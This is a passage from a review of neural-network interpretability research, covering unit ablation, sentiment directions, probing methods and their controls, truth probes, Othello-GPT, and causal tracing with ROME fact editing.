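Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's performance on test images fell. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the fall in performance was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to reduce performance less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. They warned that trying to understand a network by studying its most selective units may be misleading.

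However, they had measured selectivity for the classes a network is trained to output, and left open whether the result extends to features. This limits what the result implies about the sentiment neuron, because the Amazon model outputs bytes, and sentiment is a feature of the text rather than an output class.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the finding about overall accuracy but showed that averaging hides most of the damage to individual classes. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so a unit can be very important for a few classes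 and have little effect on overall accuracy. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, and removing more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class.

With 365 classes, almost any disturbance will hurt one of them, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's representation at random, removed one of the resulting directions and rotated the representation back. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a single unit did. This is good evidence that the units' specialisation is real. It is also compatible with the correlations that Morcos and colleagues found, because the two teams measured importance for different things.

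Testing the sentiment neuron by ablation would require measuring the effect on tone. The model's average success at predicting the next byte could barely change even if the neuron controlled every evaluative word, because most bytes in a review have little to do with sentiment. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also points out that ablating a unit shows whether a trained network uses it, but not whether the network needed to develop selective units.

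### From a neuron to a direction

Radford and colleagues suggested that sentiment might have ended up in one unit because the gates of an LSTM act on each unit separately. The residual stream of a transformer does not favor individual dimensions in this way, and many transformer neurons may respond to several unrelated things. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a direction in the model's activations, of which a sentiment neuron is the special case with all the weight on one unit.

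Researchers filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with positive or negative words and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. They then used five methods to find a direction that represented sentiment. The simplest method subtracted the average activation for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. The most elaborate, distributed alignment search, used gradient descent to find the direction along which replacing the activation's component changed the model's answer most. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was at least 0.73, where 1 means identical. The similarity between a random direction and any of the five was at most 0.024.

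To test a direction *d* of length 1, Tigges and colleagues replaced only the part of an activation *h* that lies along it, taking the new value from the activation *h*\* on a prompt with the opposite sentiment:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d* + (*h*\* · *d*)*d*.

Tigges and colleagues applied activation patching, restricted to one direction, in a single layer of Pythia-1.4b. They used 460 pairs of phrases from SST, all of which the model had classified correctly. Patching along the direction from distributed alignment search reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, compared with 17.4% for the difference of averages and 0.6% for a random direction. Much of the effect therefore depends on using a method that optimises for it. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that distributed alignment search may overfit or push activations outside their normal range. But they had found the direction using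 template sentences about films, and SST consists of real reviews, so overfitting to the template cannot explain the whole result.

They also removed the direction from every layer and every token of Pythia-2.8b. On SST reviews that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. For the published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), they repeated the ablation on IMDB, where accuracy fell to 57%, and replicated their main findings in several other model families. Unlike Donnelly and Roegiest, they changed the model's computation and scored its own answers. Their claim is also more modest than the original one about the neuron, because the model kept some accuracy after the ablation and the direction spreads over many units.

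Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy on SST to 82%, which accounts for nearly half of the total drop. This suggests that the model collects the sentiment of a clause at the comma and reads it from there later. OpenAI had similarly noticed in 2017 that the sentiment neuron changed more at the end of a sentence than at the word that carried the sentiment.

Tigges and colleagues doubted that they had found one universal direction, and thought it might be the largest shared part of several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this doubt. It reports a direction shared across tones and audiences, but when that direction is removed, the activations still differ systematically with tone and audience.

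Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, derived a similar direction from short texts about nine emotional categories, without labelling any text as positive or negative. Removing this direction lowered accuracy on SST by 5.5 to 37.2 points in three newer models, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average. However, Radwan measured accuracy with a classifier added to the model, so some of the loss may reflect what the classifier relied on rather than what the model would have answered.

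A random direction is also a weak baseline in these ablations, because it usually accounts for much less of an activation than a direction found from data. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured how much this matters in two small Qwen2.5 models. They removed seven dimensions associated with emotions, which contained between 41 and 67% of a sentiment direction computed from labelled text. On tweets, this reduced accuracy by 9.3 and 9.7 points, compared with less than 1 point for removing seven random dimensions. But removing the emotion dimensions also changed the activations more than removing the random ones, by a factor of 6 in the smaller model and 23 in the larger one, measured by squared length. When Khan and colleagues scaled the emotion removal down to match the random removal, the extra loss in accuracy shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points.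 On SST it was under 0.7 points, and no SST result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

These figures do not overturn the result of Tigges and colleagues. Khan and colleagues tested emotion dimensions in only one layer, so later layers could have recomputed sentiment from the remaining information. To match the size of the change, they also removed only about two fifths of the emotion component in the smaller model and one fifth in the larger, so a small loss does not show that the model does not need that component. Adding their sentiment direction to the activations shifted the models' answers more than adding any of 50 random directions of equal size, on both datasets and at every strength they tried.

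## Probes and the claim that BERT knows grammar

The logistic regression that led OpenAI to the sentiment neuron was a probe, and by then probes were becoming the usual way to find out what a network represents. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict an image's label from the activations *h*,

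prediction = softmax(*W h* + *b*),

and adjusted only *W* and *b*, so that the measurement left the network as it was. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of probes trained to name the object in a photograph fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, with hardly a reversal on the way.

Alain and Bengio took this to mean that later layers put information about the object into a form that a linear classifier can use. Later layers cannot contain more of this information than earlier ones, because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. The paper illustrates the point with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of the same file in hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person would need the photograph to recognize the danger in time.

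In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) probed vectors that summarise whole sentences. Their stated premise was that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector does not usefully encode that property. When interpreting their results, they also assumed the converse, that a property is encoded if a classifier can predict it, and most later work did the same.

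Their own results show that a classifier's success can mean little, because it can recover properties that nobody designed or trained a vector to record. One of their sentence vectors was the average of the vectors for the sentence's words. Given this average, a classifier placed sentences in one of eight length ranges with 45 to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common range. Replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the score. Word vectors point in many directions, so an average over more of them tends to lie closer to zero, and its size indicates the number of words. Averaging discards word order, but a classifier could still tell which of two words came first 70% of the time, probably because some words tend to precede others in English.

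### Parse trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019) made the boldest claim about grammar in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They studied two language models: ELMo, built from LSTMs, and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Neither had been trained on parse trees, diagrams that link each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. Hewitt and Manning asked whether the geometry of the models' activations nevertheless contained such trees.

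In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from Hewitt's explainer *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "chef" and "was" are one link apart in the tree, and "store" and "was" are four links apart despite being neighbours in the text. The structural probe looks for a matrix *B* that makes squared distances between word vectors match these counts:

*d*(*i*, *j*)² = (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)) · (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)).

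Training adjusts *B* to minimise the average gap between *d*(*i*, *j*)² and the number of links between words *i* and *j*, over all pairs of words in a hand-parsed corpus. Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better, possibly for a geometric reason. If every link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, two words *k* links apart are √*k* apart in space, so their squared distance is *k*.

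The recovered tree for a new sentence is the one that joins all its words with the smallest total predicted distance. The table shows the percentage of links that are correct, ignoring their direction.

| Source of the word vectors | Links correct |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, before any context | 26.8 |
| Joining each word to the next (no probe) | 48.9 |
| ELMo's architecture with a random layer | 59.8 |
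| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

This is better evidence than most probes of the time provided. The probe is too simple to learn parsing by itself, as its failure on the context-free vectors shows, and the hypothesis is specific enough to be proved false. The probe also needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, compared with BERT-large's 1,024. Hewitt and Manning concluded that entire syntax trees are embedded in the models' vector geometry. But the random layer already scores well above the simple chain, so training contributed closer to 23 points than 82. Hewitt also concedes in his explainer that a probe does not show whether a model has learned a phenomenon, only whether the model encodes it in a way that this probe can extract.

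### A pipeline in the layers

Older language software often worked in stages, first tagging parts of speech, then parsing, finding names, working out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally deciding which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that the regions of BERT responsible for each step appear in the same order.

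They trained probes for eight such tasks and used two measures of depth. For the first, the probe received a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights *s*ℓ along with everything else. The "centre of gravity" Σ ℓ · *s*ℓ is then the average layer the probe drew on. For the second, they trained one probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score, Δℓ. The "expected layer" is

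Σ ℓ · Δℓ / Σ Δℓ,

with both sums starting at layer 1. On both measures, they wrote, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference.

Individual sentences could depart from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on BERT's early layers labelled "toronto" a city, and the label changed to an organisation only after the probes had identified it as the thing being smoked. Tenney and colleagues called the work exploratory and warned that observing a pattern does not show how the network uses it. They also found that information for the more semantic tasks was spread over nearly the whole network, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of distinct stages. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, and again found that no single layer held all the important information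 for a task.

### Untrained networks and random labels

Alain and Bengio noticed in 2016 that the layers of a digit classifier were useful before any training. Passing the images through random layers cut the error of their probes from 8% to 2%. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found the same with grammar. Probes for parts of speech and for a finer set of grammatical categories did strikingly well on LSTMs with random, frozen weights. A random network scrambles its input but mostly preserves which words are present, and a probe with enough labelled examples can itself learn that "walk" is usually a verb. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probes less training data, probes on trained networks did clearly better than probes on random ones.

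Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this worry into a measurement. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag out of 45 and keeps it for every occurrence of that word. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined

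selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The next table gives their results, in percent, for three probes on the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate. But the large one could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A probe of the same size, trained to predict which word another word depends on, scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task. Dropout, the most popular method for constraining probes, did not reliably help.

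Control tasks also changed how ELMo's layers compared. Part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher on the first layer than on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's accuracy was higher because probes could more easily identify each word from it.

That explanation exposes a weakness in selectivity. If word identity is easier to extract from some representations than from others, the control score measures the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that prompts the language model for the label instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is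 still a good reason to distrust a probe, but a difference of a few points between two layers does not show which one represents grammar better.

### Description length and the information in the input

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed scoring the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy. They measured effort as the number of bits a sender would need to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block, with *n* labels from *K* classes, takes *n* log₂ *K* bits. For each later block, both sides train a probe on everything sent so far, and a label *y* to which the probe gives probability *p*(*y* | *h*) takes −log₂ *p*(*y* | *h*) bits. If the activations make the property obvious, the probe predicts the labels well after a few blocks,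 and the rest take almost no bits. Random labels need many bits for much longer, because the probe has to memorize a label for each new word. Voita and Titov found that code lengths separated real tasks from control tasks even where accuracy did not, and depended less on the probe's settings. The measure also accounts for Zhang and Bowman's result that random networks looked good only when the probe had plenty of examples.

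Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If probing is meant to measure how much information a representation *R* contains about a property *T*, one should use the best probe available, since a weaker one only underestimates it. But BERT computes *R* from the sentence *S*, and computation cannot add information, so

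I(*T*; *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *S*),

with equality if *R* loses nothing. A perfect probe on BERT would therefore report at most what a perfect probe on the raw text would report, and the exercise would measure English rather than BERT.

Alain and Bengio had cited this inequality four years earlier, and their lion example is a fair answer to it. Networks are worth probing because they change how accessible information is. But on that view, "BERT encodes syntax" has no meaning until someone specifies how strong the probe may be and how many examples it gets. Two researchers who choose differently can disagree about whether BERT encodes syntax and both be right.

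### Properties that are decodable and unused

Even when a probe passes all these checks, the network may not use the property the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the task. Probes could still detect the property in the networks' sentence vectors. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In synthetic tasks, probes performed well above chance even on properties that the researchers had added to the data as noise.

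To test use, one has to remove the property and watch the behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). The method trains a linear probe for, say, part of speech, and deletes the direction *w* (of length 1) that the probe relies on:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*.

Removing a property with several classes means removing several directions at once. A new probe trained on *h*′ can usually still detect the property, so the experimenter repeats the procedure until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The experimenter then feeds the altered activations back into BERT and measures how much worse it predicts words. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions from the original activations.

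BERT did not always use the information that probes could extract, and it sometimes depended on information in layers where probes could not extract it accurately. Linear probes could locate the beginnings and ends of phrases well above the baseline, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's predictions when it saw the full sentence with no word masked. With the target word masked, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract it accurately only towards the last layers. Removing information about names of people and places hurt most at layer 4 when the word was masked, and in the last layers when it was not, with a loss of 31 points at layer 11.

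*Amnesic Probing* describes its results as partly at odds with the pipeline, but those results have two limits. The method deletes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers are nonlinear, so they could still use information that a nonlinear probe would detect. The random control deletes the same number of directions but does not match how much of the activation they carry, which is the weakness that Khan and colleagues measured in sentiment ablations.

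### The pipeline on retest

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, statistically analysed published results that earlier researchers had judged by eye. The expected layers reported by Tenney and colleagues correlated very strongly with the textbook order of the tasks (*r* = 0.933), but the centres of gravity correlated only weakly (*r* = 0.319, *p* = 0.44). Tenney and colleagues had presented both measures as showing the same trend.

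The expected layer is also easy to misread. If a probe's score rises by 6 points at layer 1 and by 2 points at layer 21, the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 21 × 2) / 8 = 6, even though the score did not change at layer 6. BERT's results were similar in that the biggest single improvement came in the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight. The semantic tasks differed in having a long tail of small gains. The order of the tasks correlated almost as well with how evenly the gains were spread (*r* = −0.869 for concentration) as with the expected layer. A task can therefore appear late in the pipeline because its gains are spread across many layers.

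Niu and colleagues re-examined in the same way a study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), which had placed surface information such as sentence length in BERT's bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The rank correlation between each task's best layer and this scheme was 0.596, but it dropped to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. Some of the differences behind the scheme were tiny. For example, tense detection accuracy varied by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11.

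They then built a new probe, GridLoc, which learns attention weights over both layers and word positions, and trained it with 20 random seeds for 30 rounds each. The correlation was 0.503 when the surface tasks were included and 0.134 when they were left out, and the preferred layer varied across seeds and sentences. GridLoc uses attention weights to measure importance, and the earlier disputes over attention give some reason to doubt that measure. But its results agree with the reanalysis of the older figures, which does not depend on attention.

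They judged the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive", since the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers. That seems right for the order of syntax and semantics, but the finding that surface properties are easiest to read in low layers survived. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found something similar in 25 models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Linear probes identified a word's dictionary form best in the first layers and less well with depth. They read its inflection, such as tense or number, with 90 to 100% accuracy at practically every layer, so no layer stands out as the place where these models handle inflection.

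### Probes for truth

The same argument soon returned with a more consequential property. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They used no labels, so their probe could not simply learn human answers. Each yes-or-no question becomes a pair of statements, *x*⁺ with the answer "yes" and *x*⁻ with "no". The probe gives each a probability *p*, and training minimises

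(*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term is small when the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out assigning 0.5 to every statement. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average 4 points more accurate than asking the model directly, and it stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged wrong answers.

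Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that truth is only one of many properties that satisfy this formula. Take any yes-or-no property *g* of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and set *p*(*x*⁺) = *g* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *g*. The first term is then (*g* − *g*)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is 0. A probe can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without detecting truth. In practice, when Farquhar and colleagues randomly appended either "banana" or "shed" to each text, the method often found the direction that separated the two words. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method could find Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

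Removing the labels had dealt with memorisation, which control tasks detect, but it made it harder to tell which property a probe had found. A researcher who uses labels at least knows which property the probe was trained to predict. When a probe trained without labels achieves high accuracy on ordinary datasets, this supports the reading "truth" only if no other prominent property coincides with truth in those datasets.

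### Board states in Othello-GPT

Probing produced a stronger result in a toy setting. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board. Probes with a hidden layer could still recover whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same network with random weights. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong.

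Given the objections above, when a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the probe may have computed the board itself. The comparison with a random network is one response to this concern. Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach. If the probe had merely computed the board from a record of the moves, it would not let experimenters control the model's predictions in this way.

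Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next, so the direction that signals black reverses every turn and no single linear probe can track it. With the labels changed to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes were almost perfect, and adding or subtracting their directions changed the model's moves as expected. Any linear probe that fails to find a concept in a language model could likewise be failing because of the experimenters' choice of labels, and researchers there have no game rules to suggest better ones.

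### Controls in 2025 and 2026

Selectivity has become a standard check, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the baseline for probe accuracy. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang in building a part-of-speech control task, which gives each distinct word in the dataset a random tag. Li and Subramani also report selectivity for linear and nonlinear probes. Selectivity suits their inflection task better than their dictionary-form task, because a word's dictionary form can nearly be determined from the word alone, so predicting it is much like the control task.

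Other papers design the control to test for a particular shortcut. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) probes for phrases like "day to day", in which a noun repeats around a preposition. It tests whether the probe rejects lookalikes that are not examples of the construction, and scrambled versions of real examples. The probe rejected both, and it rejected the scrambled versions most reliably at layer 9. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have been responding to ungrammatical word order in general.

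*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) goes further by testing its probes against two controls. The probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and on average it exceeded the shuffled control by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat that control. Because the labels come from an intervention, the probes predict an effect that the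 activations have on the model's answer.

Most probes lack a causal connection to the model's behavior. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a linear probe is highly accurate but pushing activations along the probe's direction does not reliably change what the model does. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that sparse autoencoders also lack this causal grounding. Simple probes have since become a baseline that sparse autoencoder features have to beat.

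## Where a language model stores facts

Medical researchers use causal mediation analysis to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, called a mediator. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly but also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, a mediator with its own effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as the mediators, to measure each component's effect on the output, which probes do not measure.

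Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". Researchers can run the same sentence with and without a change, unlike doctors, who can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it.

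On sentences about two people with different occupations, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. This way of measuring an indirect effect is called activation patching. Two years later, another group used it to study where a model stores facts.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

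1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher resets one activation, at one layer and one token, to its clean value. All later computation proceeds from there.

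Writing P for the probability of "Seattle" in each run,

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points. This effect in the middle layers was a new finding, whereas a strong effect in the last layers at the end of the prompt was expected, because any information about the answer has to arrive there eventually. When Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention blocks separately, feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points and attention blocks only 1.6.

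A further test restored the residual stream at some layer but froze the feed-forward blocks at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention instead made no comparable difference. The answer therefore seems to depend on how the middle feed-forward blocks process the subject's name.

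From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts, taking in a representation of the subject and outputting facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to connect traces of activations to claims about what the weights store. It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block, *W*, as a memory that returns a value *v* = *W k* for each key *k*, the list of activations just before that matrix.

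To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the keys that the block produces at the subject's last token in a range of contexts. This gives *k*\*. It then uses gradient descent to find an output *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing much else about what it predicts for the Space Needle. Finally it changes the weights to

*W*′ = *W* + Λ (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v*\* − *W k*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*) · *k*\*),

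where *C* describes how keys vary over ordinary text. Multiplying out confirms that *W*′*k*\* = *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output changes by Λ times (*C*⁻¹*k*\*) · *k*, which is small if *k* has little in common with *k*\*. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it reads a single number from the key and uses it to scale a single output vector.

In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was a paraphrase. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also inserted the facts, but lowered that figure to 40.4%. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, and it still gave astronomy as the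 physicist Robert Millikan's field.

Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, close to where the traces peaked. The team took this as evidence of an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". However, the match was between averages over many facts, and it did not show whether the trace of a particular fact helps predict where to edit that fact.

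### Tracing and edit success compared fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each one and edited it at nine different layers, including layer 6, ROME's default for this model. Many facts had their largest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, where the established methods edit. The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

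rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before)).

If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, editing should work better there. But the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score, a measure of editing success, was close to zero in most layers and −0.13 at layer 6. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

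The test is less severe than it appears, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly when the goal was to make the model produce the right answer from the same noisy input that causal tracing uses, but even then it was a poor guide to the best layer to edit.

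These results show that a successful ROME edit does not confirm where a fact is stored. If an edit works almost as well at layer 1 or layer 25 as at layer 6, its success at layer 6 is no evidence that the fact was there. The results also refute the assumption that a fact's trace shows where to edit it, but they do not show that the traces are wrong. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to find where activations carry information about a fact. They also credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens.

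Hase and colleagues also suggest a weaker version of Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle block could hold any fact. In their version, many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They find this puzzling because earlier research found that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. Meng and colleagues had relied on research that found the order of layers could change with minimal effect.

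### How the method moves the peak

The traces depended on how Meng and colleagues had set up the experiment. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated it on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They compared adding noise with swapping in a different name, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", which leaves the model with a normal sentence. The effect of restoring feed-forward blocks peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was hardly visible with the swap. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

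Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. In a different task, where the model chooses between two names, they found that noise disrupted attention heads that kept working normally after a swap. A second reason may be that noise also removes the information that the subject is a landmark, which a swap preserves. A component that restores only this information may therefore still raise the probability of "Paris". Zhang and Nanda do not call the results with noise illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap gave a sharper peak than noise did.

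The measure of success also matters. The table shows the total effect of restoring feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, divided by the total effect of restoring them at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Effect measured in probability | Effect measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When importance is measured with noise and logit differences, the middle tokens matter more than the last one. The importance of the last token, which Hase and colleagues had not disputed, therefore depends partly on how it is measured.

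Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring feed-forward blocks at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with the summed effects of restoring each block separately. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 blocks together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums, while the peak for single blocks was weak. The blocks may do part of their work jointly, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the tall peak is an effect of the group and can't be attributed to its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects where possible, measuring logit differences and starting with single layers.

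### Whether the edited weights hold knowledge

Even if an edit doesn't show where a fact is stored, it could still show that feed-forward weights contain something like facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned this too in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They tested ROME and an earlier method that attributes each fact to between two and five "knowledge neurons".

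The earlier method located grammar as readily as facts. In BERT, it found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" that weren't used in the search. But it also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to track which words tend to occur with plural nouns. Silencing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form, so the rest of the network was usually enough to determine the choice.

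ROME changed answers far more reliably, succeeding on over 96% of the facts Niu and colleagues tested, but the changes did not spread as a change of belief would. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". A model edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which edits carried over to about 90% of paraphrases but only about 50% of simple inferences, such as concluding that someone studied in Boston after their university was changed to Harvard.

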